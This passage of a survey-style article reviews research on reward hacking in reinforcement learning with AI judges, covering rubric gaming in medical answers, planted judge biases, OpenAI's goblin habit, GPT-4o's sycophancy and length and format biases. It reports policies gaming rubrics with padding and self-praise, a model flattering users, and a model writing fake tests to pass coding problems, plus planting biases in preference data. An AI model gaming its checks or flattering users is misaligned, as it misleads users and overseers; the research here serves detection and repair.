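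A policy trained with grades from Gemma 4 26B, an open-weight model, scored 0.45. Grading 1,000 tasks cost about $0.45 with Gemma and $133 with Claude Opus 4.6, one of the reference judges. On the harder HealthBench questions, Gemma and Qwen3-8B agreed with the reference judges about equally well. The policy trained with Gemma was one of the best on those questions, but the one trained with Qwen3-8B ended up worse than the untrained policy.

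Agreement helped identify very weak verifiers, some of which made policies worse. Otherwise it was unreliable, perhaps because, unlike exposure, it doesn't account for how often the policy triggers each error. Plesner and colleagues also graded every policy against rubrics, so their scores can't reveal faults in the rubrics.

### When the rubric is at fault

A verifier can apply a rubric correctly and still reward a worse answer. To look for this, Mahmoud and colleagues compared the untrained policy with the final policy from the strong-verifier medical run. The panel of three models preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when judging with the rubrics, but preferred the untrained policy on 78.4% when judging without them. The table gives the panel's average ratings without the rubrics, on a scale from 1 to 7.

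| Quality | Untrained policy | Trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The likely cause is that the rubrics mostly reward responses for what they include. In a sample of 500 prompts, 90.2% of the weight went to criteria that reward a response for containing something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a type of formatting. Only 8.6% went to criteria that check for errors or unwanted content. Listing what a good answer should include is much easier than listing every way an answer could mislead or ramble.

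The policy's behavior followed these incentives. The share of "include this" criteria it met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of "avoid this" criteria fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The policy improved most on safety disclaimers, from 25.6% to 60.4%. These disclaimers resemble the comforting boilerplate in Constitutional AI. The average response grew from about 2,100 characters to 5,800.

The fall in factual correctness may partly reflect longer answers. For a given prompt, responses that met more of the "include this" criteria tended to contain more false claims, but the share of claims that were false hardly changed. The rating scale counts errors and gives the lowest score to answers with five or more, so a longer answer can score lower even if its individual sentences are just as accurate. The judges were also instructed to rank a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully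 accurate answer. Different instructions might have weakened their preference for the untrained policy, although a patient could reasonably share that preference.

On HealthBench, where 22.5% of the weight goes to "avoid this" criteria, the trained policy's overall rating was only 0.24 points below the untrained one's. That fits the explanation, but HealthBench also has different prompts, which could account for the small gap. Verifier quality also mattered. In medicine, the overall rating fell about twice as far with the weak verifier as with the strong one.

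Better rubrics could help. Gupta and Joshi cite a comparison in which policies trained on rubrics written with reference answers scored 35.9 on HealthBench, compared with 32.0 for rubrics written without them. *RubricArmor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) searches for faults in each rubric before training begins. In the paper's example, a rubric for a question about the capital of France checks only for "Paris", so an answer that places Paris in Asia gets full marks. One model writes a bad answer that passes the rubric, then the system confirms that the answer is bad and revises the rubric to catch it. This repeats for up to seven rounds.

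With this change, rubrics gave the better of two answers the higher score 77.1% of the time, up from 70.1%. When the model described possible faults but did not write a bad answer, the rate was 71.7%. Policies trained on the repaired rubrics did best in 13 of 15 comparisons with other ways of generating rubrics. The evidence of less reward hacking is indirect, because the study compared finished policies and did not track proxy and gold rewards during training.

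### A stopping signal from the policy's own probabilities

It is expensive to have three frontier models grade every criterion at every checkpoint. Mahmoud and colleagues also devised a measure that needs no outside judge, the *self-internalisation gap*. At each checkpoint, the policy receives the rubric as part of its instructions and writes ten responses to each of 300 prompts. The researchers then calculate how probable the policy finds those responses with the rubric and without it:

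gap = average log-probability per token without the rubric − average log-probability per token with the rubric

The gap is normally negative. If the average is −1.3 without the rubric and −1.0 with it, the gap is −0.3, so a typical token is about 74% as likely without the rubric. As the gap approaches zero, the policy's ordinary responses become more like those it writes when given the rubric.

Those responses make a good target because following a rubric is much easier than guessing what it contains. The panel gave the untrained policy a score of 0.75 when it was given the medical rubrics, while the policy trained with the weak verifier never scored above 0.38 without them.

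In all four runs, the gap tracked the panel's reward closely, with correlations of 0.91 to 0.97. With the weak verifier, the gap and the panel's reward peaked partway through training, within 100 steps of each other, while the verifier's reward peaked at or near the end. A developer could therefore stop training when the gap stops improving. In the medical runs with the weak verifier and three sizes of policy, this rule gave a panel reward at most 0.13% below its peak. Waiting for the verifier's reward to peak gave a panel reward 0.45% to 1.81% below its peak, so the rule helped only slightly.

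The gap can't detect a fault in the rubric, because it takes the rubric's criteria as its target. In the strong medical run, the gap kept improving until near the end of training, although the panel, judging without rubrics, preferred the untrained policy.

### Planting a bias to date the start of hacking

In an ordinary training run, nobody knows exactly when hacking began or which of the judge's many biases caused it. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, built an environment called CHERRL in which both are known. One judge scores each response against the rubric, and another checks only for a feature that the researchers have chosen to reward:

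reward = rubric score + 0.5 × (1 if the feature is present, otherwise 0)

They trained Qwen3-4B on HealthBench and on VerInstruct, a set of instruction-following tasks, using Qwen3.5-27B for both judges. The planted biases favoured particular words, a warm tone with good wishes, self-praise, or a fixed three-part format. They used the rubric score to measure real quality, though it too comes from a language model. In a small check, it differed from the researchers' own grades by 0.095 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1.

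They define the start of hacking as the point when the bonus makes up a noticeable part of the average reward and the feature is common among the highest-scoring responses. They tried 12 combinations of thresholds and used the most frequent start date. The policy exploited the bias in six of the eight runs.

| Task | Planted bias | Onset (training step) | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | Tone | 68 | 1.02 |
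| HealthBench | Words | 91 | 0.91 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 460 | 0.57 |
| VerInstruct | Words | 116 | 1.09 |
| VerInstruct | Format | 301 | 0.86 |
| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 478 | 0.53 |

Wang and colleagues saw no hacking with the tone bias on VerInstruct or the format bias on HealthBench. They suspect the policy rarely produced those features on those tasks and would have needed more training to discover the bonus.

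The odds ratio in the last column measures how strongly a feature is associated with real success early in training. It divides the odds of finding the feature in a successful response by the odds of finding it in an unsuccessful one. If 20% of successful responses and 10% of unsuccessful ones contain the feature, the ratio is (0.2/0.8)/(0.1/0.9) = 2.25. A ratio below 1 means the feature is more common in unsuccessful responses.

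Within each task, the policy took longer to exploit biases with lower ratios. A plausible reason is that training already reinforces features that accompany good answers. Self-praise mostly accompanied poor answers, so it had to overcome a lower rubric score. The pattern is less consistent across tasks. Wang and colleagues reran two of the settings with bonuses of 0.3 and 1.0 instead of 0.5 and report that the relationship held. But with both bonuses, the policy began exploiting the VerInstruct format bias much later than the HealthBench word bias, even though the format bias had a higher ratio. Six biases on two tasks are too few to establish whether the ratio predicts how soon a bias is exploited.

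Once hacking began, it seemed to spread faster when the policy could produce the feature more easily. When asked directly, Qwen3-4B produced the favoured words, tone or self-praise at least 95% of the time but the three-part format only 66% of the time. The three-part format took about 140 steps to spread from 20% to 30% of responses, whatever the size of the bonus. On HealthBench, the favoured words spread from 20% to 60% in 18 to 29 steps.

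The original model scored 42.8 on HealthBench, and training without a planted bias raised this to 47.4. The policy that learned self-praise scored 36.1, below the original model. The policies that learned the word and tone biases still improved slightly, to 44.4 and 43.2.

### An agent that reads the training log

Because CHERRL identifies when hacking starts, it can be used to test methods for detecting that point. Wang and colleagues built an agent that reads a training log containing the prompts, responses, rubrics and total rewards, but not the separate rubric scores or the planted bonus. The agent compares early and late responses, proposes a shortcut the policy may have learned, measures how often the shortcut appears at different training steps, and narrows down when the shortcut began to spread.

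The best version, which used Qwen3.5-plus, detected hacking in all six runs. Its dates were off by 20 steps on average. Most of that error came from the VerInstruct format run, where it was 82 steps late but still within the range of dates given by the 12 threshold combinations. Only two of its dates fell outside those ranges, by five and six steps. Each search cost about five cents.

Anthropic's general-purpose coding agent, Claude Code, also detected all six cases but dated them less accurately, with an average error of 33 steps when it used the same Qwen model. A simpler monitor, which judged the responses from each sampled step separately, missed three of the six cases even when it could see the rewards. Ending an answer with an offer of further help looks suspicious only when almost every answer ends that way.

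The agent was better at identifying when a shortcut began than what it was. In the HealthBench word run, it found the repeated phrase "feel free" but labelled the problem as length inflation. The evaluation also included only runs with hacking, so its false-alarm rate is unknown. The two runs in which the policy ignored the planted bias would have been a natural way to test for false alarms. In practice, a developer would also face several weaker biases at once, without knowing whether any hacking had occurred.

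### Leaving out criteria at random

If the rubric never changes, a shortcut that satisfies one criterion earns reward every time. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) makes that reward less reliable by leaving a random selection of criteria, typically 30% or 50%, out of the reward at each training step. All responses to the same prompt are scored on the same remaining criteria, so GRPO can still compare them fairly. Evaluation uses the full rubric.

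On average, this doesn't change what training rewards. Suppose that a response's score on criterion k is a weighted amount aₖ above its group's average, and that dropout removes each criterion with probability f. Before GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, the response's total lead has

mean = (1 − f) × Σaₖ

variance = f(1 − f) × Σaₖ²

Dropout shrinks the mean by the same factor for every response, so it affects responses differently only through the variance. For example, with f = 0.5, a response that leads by 4 points on one criterion and a response that leads by 1 point on each of four criteria both have a mean lead of 2. The narrow lead has a variance of 4 and disappears half the time, while the broad lead has a variance of 1 and disappears one time in 16. Training should therefore reinforce broad improvements more steadily than single-criterion tricks. Yang and colleagues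 present this as the motivation for dropout, not as an established explanation of its results.

They trained Qwen3 policies of three sizes on RubricHub's medical and science prompts, with GPT-4o-mini as the verifier. Every 20 steps, the gold judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded the policies on two other question sets, HealthBench-Hard for medicine and ResearchQA for science. The table gives results for the 8-billion-parameter policy. Overclaiming is the share of criteria that the verifier credits and the gold judge rejects.

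| Subject | Dropout | Peak gold score | Average gold score, steps 400–600 | Average overclaiming, steps 400–600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | None | 31.2% | 28.2% | 40.4% |
| Medicine | 30% | 30.9% | 29.2% | 38.9% |
| Medicine | 50% | 31.5% | 30.1% | 37.2% |
| Science | None | 67.5% | 50.4% | 37.3% |
| Science | 30% | 69.4% | 56.8% | 29.8% |
| Science | 50% | 69.8% | 57.4% | 29.5% |

Without dropout, responses late in training consisted largely of repeated headings and placeholder lists, and in science all of them ran to the length limit. Policies trained with dropout wrote more varied responses. But at 60% dropout, the average medical score fell to 27.7%, slightly below the score without dropout.

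Rubrics often repeat a requirement in different words, which weakens the method. If three criteria state the same requirement, dropping each with a probability of 50% removes all three only 12.5% of the time. A variant called Block Dropout groups criteria with similar wording and keeps or drops each group as a whole, which removes the requirement 50% of the time. In the main comparisons, it raised the average gold score by a further 0.8 to 2.8 points.

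### Less hacking or slower training?

Several results count against the explanation that dropout merely slowed training, which would also delay the decline and make the model look better at step 600. All three 8-billion-parameter science runs peaked near step 200, and dropout barely affected the reward on the training prompts. The advantage of dropout also persisted when Yang and colleagues extended the 8-billion-parameter runs without dropout and with 50% dropout to two full passes through the data.

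They also compared checkpoints with equal overclaiming, which would have equal gold scores if dropout only delayed the same decline. In medicine, at 40% overclaiming, the gold score was 28.5% without dropout and 31.3% with 50% dropout. In science, at 35% overclaiming, the scores were 50.8% and 52.5%. Dropout therefore seems to reduce hacking as well as delay it, but much of the decline remains. By step 600, the gold score in science had fallen 21.5 points from its peak without dropout and 16.4 points with 50% dropout.

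The evidence is stronger for science than for medicine, where the gains are small and nearly every setting had only one run. The exception was the 4-billion-parameter medical policy, which Yang and colleagues trained twice with 50% dropout and twice with Block Dropout. The two runs with 50% dropout averaged 26.2% and 23.1%, compared with 23.2% without dropout. Block Dropout did better than ordinary dropout in the later pair of runs and worse in the earlier pair.

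## OpenAI's personality reward that favoured goblins

The goblin bias arose unintentionally in a product with hundreds of millions of users. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how several generations of ChatGPT's models developed a habit of putting goblins, gremlins and other creatures into their metaphors. No evaluation score fell. A single "little goblin" could be charming, and the habit became a problem only across many responses, as with the comforting phrases in Constitutional AI.

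The first clear sign came in November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1. Users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, so OpenAI began checking for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen a few mentions of goblins and gremlins asked OpenAI to include both words in the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and "gremlin" by 52%. OpenAI didn't find this especially alarming at the time. It gives no absolute rates, and a 175% rise could mean going from 1 mention in 100,000 responses to 2.75.

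The creatures became even more common with GPT-5.4, and a second analysis traced many of them to users who had chosen "Nerdy", one of ChatGPT's optional personalities. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions, which made the mentions about 78 times as frequent per response under Nerdy as elsewhere.

Some of that was to be expected, because the personality's system prompt, a block of instructions placed before the conversation, described the model as a "nerdy, playful and wise AI mentor" and asked for playful language. But mentions of goblins seemed to become more common with each release, so OpenAI suspected that its training was amplifying them.

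### The audit

OpenAI used Codex, its coding agent, to compare outputs from reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs from the same task that didn't. Keeping the task the same matters because answers about fantasy games will mention goblins more often than answers about tax, and may also score differently. The reward signal designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out immediately. It favoured the outputs with either word in 76.2% of the datasets in the audit.

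OpenAI doesn't say how many datasets there were. The smallest number that gives 76.2% is 21, with the reward favouring the creatures in 16. An unbiased reward would favour them in at least 16 of 21 datasets about 1.3% of the time. If OpenAI had checked 20 unbiased rewards, there would be roughly a 24% chance of at least one result this strong. The finding is more convincing than this suggests, though, because the reward that stood out was the one for the personality in which the goblins were concentrated.

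The size of the preference is also missing, since a dataset counts the same whether the creature words scored slightly or much higher. *Alignment Tampering* (2026) reports this kind of figure for the keyword "AI". In its test, GPT-4.1-mini wrote similar responses with and without the keyword to 1,000 prompts. One reward model gave a mean score of 5.84 to the responses with the keyword and 5.23 to those without, and preferred the version with the keyword in 76.9% of pairs. Four outside reward models more often preferred the version without it.

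Even a slight preference could have been enough. Suppose a feature earns u extra points of reward, and a KL penalty costs β points per unit of divergence. If the feature has no other effect on the reward, the best policy under that penalty has

new odds of the feature = old odds × exp(u/β)

For a rare word, a 175% rise multiplies the odds by about 2.75, which requires u to be about equal to β. With the penalty of 0.05 used in the earlier gibberish calculation, an advantage of 0.05 points would produce this rise. OpenAI doesn't report what penalty it used, if any, or how much weight it gave the Nerdy reward relative to its other rewards.

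OpenAI does not explain how it built the reward. It probably used a trained reward model or a prompted LLM judge, because no simple rule can measure playfulness. The goblins are therefore a probable but unconfirmed example of AI feedback going wrong.

### Did the word itself earn the reward?

The Nerdy reward was supposed to favour playfulness, and responses that mention goblins may also be more playful in other ways. OpenAI's comparison can't separate the effect of mentioning goblins from the effect of that other playfulness. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) shows how misleading such comparisons can be and proposes a correction.

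When a language model rewrites a response to change one feature, it tends to change other things too, which can distort estimates of how that feature affects the score. In one test by Reber and colleagues, a film review full of typos began with a vowel and scored −7.6. GPT-4o rewrote it to begin with a consonant, but also fixed the typos without being asked, and the score rose to −5.6. Comparing these two versions would suggest that the opening vowel had lowered the score by two points. The researchers then had GPT-4o rewrite the new version to begin with a vowel again, and it still scored −5.6. Comparing the two rewrites gives the correct effect, zero, because both have had their typos fixed.

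For goblins, a developer would remove the goblin from a response, put one back, and compare the scores of the two rewrites. The method assumes that removing a goblin has the same side effects as adding one. That may not hold here, since adding a goblin can require a whole new metaphor, while removing one may require only a deletion.

Whether the reward favours goblins directly or only favours playfulness matters more for repairing the reward than for predicting what training will do. Training reinforces whole responses, so a reward for playfulness can still spread goblins if they tend to appear in the most playful answers. In that case, penalising the word would remove the goblins, but the policy could then develop another whimsical tic.

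### How the goblins left the Nerdy personality

OpenAI applied the reward only to responses written under the Nerdy prompt, yet a third of goblin mentions came from responses without it. To find out why, OpenAI tracked mentions during training with and without the prompt. As mentions increased with the prompt, they increased by nearly the same proportion without it.

The model uses the same weights with and without the Nerdy system prompt, which is only part of its input. It gives every possible next token a score and converts the scores into probabilities. If training raises the score for "goblin" by the same amount in both conditions, the odds of the word grow by the same factor. This would explain the matching proportions, although OpenAI didn't test it.

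In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied what determines how far such a habit spreads. They fine-tuned copies of two small open models on example responses that mentioned goblins, instead of using a reward. Each copy was trained with a different system prompt, and they then counted goblin mentions under other prompts. The training prompt made a large difference. When Qwen3-4B learned the habit under "You are a helpful assistant", it mentioned goblins in 56.0% of responses with that prompt and 39.4% with others. Habits learned under more unusual personas mostly did not spread to other prompts.

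They suggest this is because a model has a default persona that influences its behaviour under every prompt. Training in a context close to the default changes that persona, while training in a distant context has a more local effect. For each prompt, they measured how far the model's internal activations were from those it had with no system prompt. Across goblins and three other behaviours, greater distance correlated with less spreading, with average correlations of 0.72 for Qwen3-4B and 0.59 for Llama-3.1-8B.

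One of their prompts was the opening sentence of OpenAI's Nerdy prompt. When they trained with that sentence, the habit hardly spread to other prompts, and the rate of goblin mentions was about 62 percentage points higher under the training prompt than under the others. This may be consistent with OpenAI's finding despite the apparent conflict, because OpenAI reports relative increases, and a tiny rate is still tiny after a fivefold rise.

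Earlier training may also explain why the habit spread at OpenAI. When Zhao and colleagues taught a model the habit under only one of three persona prompts, the average rate of mentions was 63.8% with the training prompt and 0.4% with the others. When the model had already learned the habit with no system prompt, the rates were 72.8% and 68.0%. Most of the 68.0% came from that first round of training, which had produced 46.4% on its own. But the second round also raised the rate with the other prompts, instead of only with the training prompt.

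The same study found that a different habit, cheating on coding tests, transferred strongly from one prompt to another in reinforcement learning. Qwen3-4B was trained with GRPO on coding problems that it could pass by writing its own fake test, using a prompt that described it as an expert programmer. After training, it cheated on 49.8% of problems with that prompt and 53.6% with a prompt that told it not to reward hack.

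The verbal tic also spread beyond the Nerdy personality through OpenAI's training data. Developers often reuse a model's own outputs as examples for supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate them. OpenAI searched the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 and found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin". It also identified mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as tics, but found that most mentions of frogs were legitimate. The next model had learned the tic from rewarded outputs and would then produce more of it, which later training could reward or reuse.

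Imitation alone would reproduce the frequency of goblins in the data. The loop amplifies them only if some step selects for them, such as another round of reward or a preference for high-scoring outputs when choosing examples. OpenAI doesn't say how it chose the examples, whether they kept the Nerdy prompt, or how much each route contributed. Examples without the prompt would have taught the model to mention goblins by default.

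### Why GPT-5.5 kept the habit

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and creature mentions from GPT-5.4 Thinking dropped. OpenAI also removed the reward that favoured goblins and filtered examples with creature words out of the training data. These changes came too late for GPT-5.5, which had started training before OpenAI found the cause. GPT-5.5 launched without the Nerdy personality, but it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did without Nerdy.

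Employees noticed the habit as soon as they tested GPT-5.5 in Codex. OpenAI responded with an instruction, which The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* quotes in full. It forbids talk of six named creatures, from goblins to pigeons, and of any other animal unless it is "absolutely and unambiguously relevant". According to Gizmodo's *‘The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us’*, the instruction appeared twice in the prompt, which OpenAI had published a few days before explaining it. The instruction suppresses the words but leaves the learned habit in place. OpenAI also published a command for users who wanted to remove the instruction.

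A training penalty might have contained the goblin habit earlier. Zhao and colleagues repeated their "helpful assistant" experiment with a KL penalty on changes to the model's responses when it had no system prompt. Goblin mentions fell from 39.4% to 4.5% under other prompts but stayed high, at 61.0%, under the training prompt. The penalty protects the default persona even if nobody knows which habit to look for, but it would not have removed the goblins from the Nerdy personality.

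### Flattery in GPT-4o

A year earlier, OpenAI had a more serious failure. An update to GPT-4o, which reached all users on 25 April 2025, made the model sycophantic, meaning it told people what they wanted to hear. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the model flattered users, validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the system prompt late on Sunday 27 April and began restoring the previous version of the model the next day.

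The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Because these ratings came from people, the case provides little evidence about AI judges specifically, but it does show how a new reward can counteract an old one. OpenAI believes the update's changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Several of the changes, including better use of memory and fresher data, had looked beneficial when tested separately.

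Suppose a candid answer scores 1.0 on the primary signal and 0.4 on user ratings, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. With weights of 80% and 20%, the candid answer scores higher overall, 0.88 to 0.66. With equal weights, the flattering one scores higher, 0.75 to 0.70. A developer who checked each signal separately would miss this change because the signals themselves are the same.

The update then passed OpenAI's tests. Offline evaluations, which use fixed sets of prompts, generally looked good, but none of those used to approve a release specifically measured sycophancy. In A/B tests, which give a new model to a small share of users and compare the results, people seemed to like it. The A/B tests used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. The thumbs ratings were the same kind of data that the new reward came from, so a policy that had learned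 to collect approval would naturally do well on them, even among new users.

Some of OpenAI's expert testers reported that the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI launched it anyway because of the positive results from users, and later called this the wrong decision. It promised to add sycophancy evaluations to its release process and to treat behaviour and personality problems as grounds for blocking a launch, even when the evidence is qualitative and the A/B tests look good. It also planned an optional early testing phase for users. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI had blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and said it would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. It also promised users a choice of default personalities. Training for a feature of this kind later produced the goblins.

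Targeted measurement seems to have helped reduce sycophancy. *GPT-5s Are Alive* quotes OpenAI's figures for GPT-5's main non-reasoning model. It scored 0.052 on an offline sycophancy test, where lower is better, compared with 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o. In early tests on live traffic, sycophancy was 69% less common in responses to free users and 75% less common in responses to paid ones. *GPT-5s Are Alive* also raises the concern that training against obvious flattery may leave a subtler kind that users don't notice.

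### Looking for a feature nobody has named

A paired comparison can test whether a reward favours goblins, but only after someone thinks to check for them. OpenAI thought to check because one researcher happened to see a few. *The Goblins Are the Paperclips*, a forum post about the episode, points out that a single odd noun is unusually easy to notice and search for. A reward could just as easily spread a change in how often a model uses its tools or how confident it sounds. The post argues that such changes are probably much more common than the ones people spot. This is plausible, but the post offers no measurements.

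Some recent methods try to generate the suspicions automatically. *BiasScope* (2026) does this for LLM judges. It alters test answers using biases already known to affect judges, collects a judge's explanations for its mistakes, and has a second model search those explanations for new biases. It then adds any that hold up in further tests to the list for the next round.

*RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to explain a reward model's choices. Given two responses to the same prompt, the explainer proposes features that might account for the higher score. Each feature is then added to the lower-scoring response and removed from the higher-scoring one. If the first score rises and the second falls, the feature passes, and the explainer learns to propose more like it. On three reward models, 41% to 48% of the best trained explainers' proposals passed both tests, compared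 with 35% to 38% for GPT-4o without this training. More than half of the proposals still failed, so they are better treated as leads than as findings. He and colleagues also have to search the successful proposals for features that look unrelated to quality, and this search might well miss a playful metaphor under a Nerdy prompt because it looks like a legitimate preference.

Rare features are also hard to find, because an explainer can only propose features that appear in the responses it is given. If one response in 1,000 mentions a goblin, a sample of 1,000 pairs will contain about two such responses. OpenAI's audit avoided this problem by searching its training outputs for "goblin", but only because OpenAI already knew which word to look for.

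## Length and format biases, and what happens when one is removed

Length is much easier to monitor than a stray noun like "goblin", because every response has a length and a program can measure it. Length bias is also one of the oldest known biases. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) traces it to the first uses of RLHF on language models, when trained policies already wrote longer responses than the models they started from.

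Length bias starts in the comparisons. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *From Lists to Emojis*, found that the answers preferred by visitors to Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots, averaged 192 words, against 160 for the rejected ones. On the AlpacaEval benchmark, with GPT-4 as the judge, the averages were 325 and 239. Longer answers often contain more information, so some of this preference is justified. But a reward model can learn length itself as a cue, as Gao and colleagues warned, and it is easier for a policy to make an answer longer than to make it more insightful.

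*A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Goyal and colleagues, 2023), the best-known early study, found correlations of 0.55 to 0.72 between reward and length on three datasets, as Lamparth and colleagues report. Balancing the training data by length cut the highest correlation to −0.13, but the reward model's accuracy on that dataset also fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely better than guessing. That drop would suggest the model had learned little besides length, although accuracy fell by only 3.2 points in a later replication.

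### Planting a format bias with a few hundred pairs

To see whether judges reward formatting itself, Zhang and colleagues built pairs of responses that differed in only one feature, with 200 pairs per feature. Counting ties as half, GPT-4 Turbo preferred the version with bold type 89.5% of the time, the one with emojis 87% and the one with a list 76%. FsfairX, an open reward model, preferred bold type 95.5% of the time and lists 68.5%. Other researchers had retrained FsfairX to remove several biases that didn't include formatting. The retrained model preferred bold type less often, at 77.5%, but lists more often, at 84%.

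They then planted a formatting bias in a set of preference pairs labelled with GPT-4's scores. They deleted every example containing one formatting feature, then added a small number of pairs in which the version with that feature won.

| Planted pairs, as a share of the data | Prefers bold version | Prefers list version |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| 0.14% | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 66.0% | 74.0% |
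| 0.70% | 88.0% | 77.5% |

The 0.70% amounts to 500 pairs at most. So few were probably enough partly because nothing else in the cleaned data contradicted them. The two responses in each planted pair also differed only in formatting, so the reward model could fit the pair only by learning to reward the formatting.

Policies exploited the bias. When bold pairs made up 0.7% of a reward model's training data and list pairs 1.4%, using that model to choose the best of 256 responses raised the share with bold type from 42.8% to 51.9% and the share with lists from 57.1% to 64.4%. Training had a larger effect on a model that had rarely used bold type.

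| Policy | Responses with bold type | Responses with lists |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.4% | 27.0% |
| DPO on one batch of responses | 4.2% | 44.8% |
| DPO in three rounds | 26.9% | 55.6% |
| PPO | 22.7% | 46.9% |

Single-batch DPO learns only from the starting model's responses, which almost never contained bold type. Iterative DPO samples new responses after each round, so when a pattern that the reward model scores highly becomes more common in one round, it appears in more of the responses scored in the next. Zhang and colleagues saw the same amplification in iterative runs where only 0.35% bold pairs or 0.7% list pairs had been added.

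The experiment didn't include iterative DPO or PPO with a clean reward model, so it can't show how much of the rise came from the planted pairs. A public model trained from the same starting point by iterative DPO, without planted pairs, used bold type in 41.5% of its responses, so ordinary preference data can evidently increase bolding at least as much as planted pairs can.

### How the repairs work

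The simplest repair subtracts a length term from the reward:

repaired reward = reward − λ × length

A developer can choose λ by hand or estimate the correction from data. Post-hoc reward calibration (2025) fits a smooth curve to the average score at each length and subtracts it from the scores. The method needs no retraining, but it assumes that true quality doesn't depend on length.

ODIN (2024) instead trains one network with two outputs, a quality score q and a length score s. The usual preference loss applies to their sum, and a second loss separates them:

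separation loss = |correlation of q with length| − correlation of s with length

Minimising this pushes everything that tracks length into s, which the developer discards before training a policy on q. In the original experiments, ODIN's policies outscored ordinary policies whose responses were the same length. Two re-implementations found no advantage, but one compared policies whose responses differed in length, and in the other the ODIN policy ended up worse than its starting model, so that run may have failed.

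Zhang and colleagues adapted this design to formatting by counting bold words or list items instead of length. Bold type appears in so few responses that many training batches contain none, which leaves the correlation undefined. They therefore grouped the formatted responses together and skipped the second loss elsewhere. The preference for bold type fell from 89.0% to 50.5% and the preference for lists from 92.5% to 53.0%, with little or no loss of accuracy on RewardBench. Deleting every pair with a formatted response also removed the bias, but it discarded 57% of the data and made the reward model less accurate. Zhang and colleagues used the repaired model to rank existing chatbots and did not train a policy on it.

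A third approach changes the training pairs so that the unwanted feature doesn't predict which response is preferred. For length, a developer might pad an answer without adding content and label the two versions as equally good. RRM (2025) covers many features at once by attaching responses to the wrong prompts. A moved response keeps its length and formatting but loses its relevance, so the reward model has to learn relevance. CROME (2026) uses a language model to list what should make an answer good and builds altered pairs from the list. Kim, Oh and Lee (2026) generate counterfactual pairs specifically for length.

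The table gives the AlpacaEval win rates that Lamparth and colleagues collected for these three methods. The rates are statistically corrected for length.

| Repair | Policy and training | Ordinary reward model | Repaired reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| RRM | Gemma-2-9B, DPO | 33.5% | 52.5% |
| Kim, Oh and Lee | OpenLLaMA-3B, PPO | 19.0% | 37.2% |
| CROME | Gemma-2-9B, three rounds of DPO | 52.4% | 59.9% |

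All three repaired policies also wrote shorter answers. None of the results has an error estimate, and the length correction is imperfect. Telling one model to write longer or shorter answers moved its corrected win rate between 23% and 29%. A shift of that size could explain much of CROME's gain, but not the other two gains.

*BiasReducer* (2026) edits existing reward models. One version raised accuracy on three benchmarks by an average of 6.2, 15.7 and 6.0 percentage points across five reward models.

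### When removing one bias strengthens another

Lamparth and colleagues argue that results like these can hide a new problem, which they call *reward bias substitution*. Unwanted features tend to be correlated, so removing the reward for one can change how much of another the policy produces.

Suppose a policy's answers vary in length, confidence and accuracy, all normally distributed and measured in standard deviations. The reward model adds the three together with equal weight, although only accuracy matters. Longer answers contain more hedging, so length has a correlation of −0.5 with confidence. Its correlation with accuracy is 0.3, and confidence and accuracy are uncorrelated. Under a KL penalty of strength β, the best policy shifts the average of each feature j by

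shift in j = Σₖ (correlation of j with k × reward weight of k) / β

With β = 1, the shifts from the starting policy are:

| Feature | Original reward | Length term removed |
|---|---|---|
| Length | +0.8 | −0.2 |
| Confidence | +0.5 | +1.0 |
| Accuracy | +1.3 | +1.0 |

Removing the reward for length shortens the answers as intended, but the rise in confidence doubles, even though the reward for confidence hasn't changed. Rewarding length had also encouraged hedging, which partly offset the reward for confidence. Accuracy falls because the longer answers had been slightly more accurate.

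The outcome depends on the correlations in the starting policy. The next table shows how removing the same length term affects four starting policies.

| Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with accuracy | Change in confidence | Change in accuracy | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.3 | 0 | +0.3 | Successful repair |
| −0.5 | −0.3 | +0.5 | +0.3 | Improvement with a side effect |
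| −0.5 | +0.3 | +0.5 | −0.3 | Harmful substitution |
| 0 | +0.3 | 0 | −0.3 | Overcorrection |

A benchmark with a fixed set of responses gives the same result in all four cases, because the responses and the two reward models are the same. Knowing the true quality of every benchmark response wouldn't help tell the cases apart either, since they differ only in the policy. Lamparth and colleagues prove their main theorem with a construction of this kind. They also note that a repair can change the spread of the scores. Halving every score doesn't change any rankings, but it affects the best policy exactly as doubling β would.

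Their definition of substitution is broad because it counts any change in another unwanted feature, even a welcome one. For example, if length and confidence had a correlation of +0.5, removing the length term would make the policy less confident, and that would count as substitution.

### A length penalty in training

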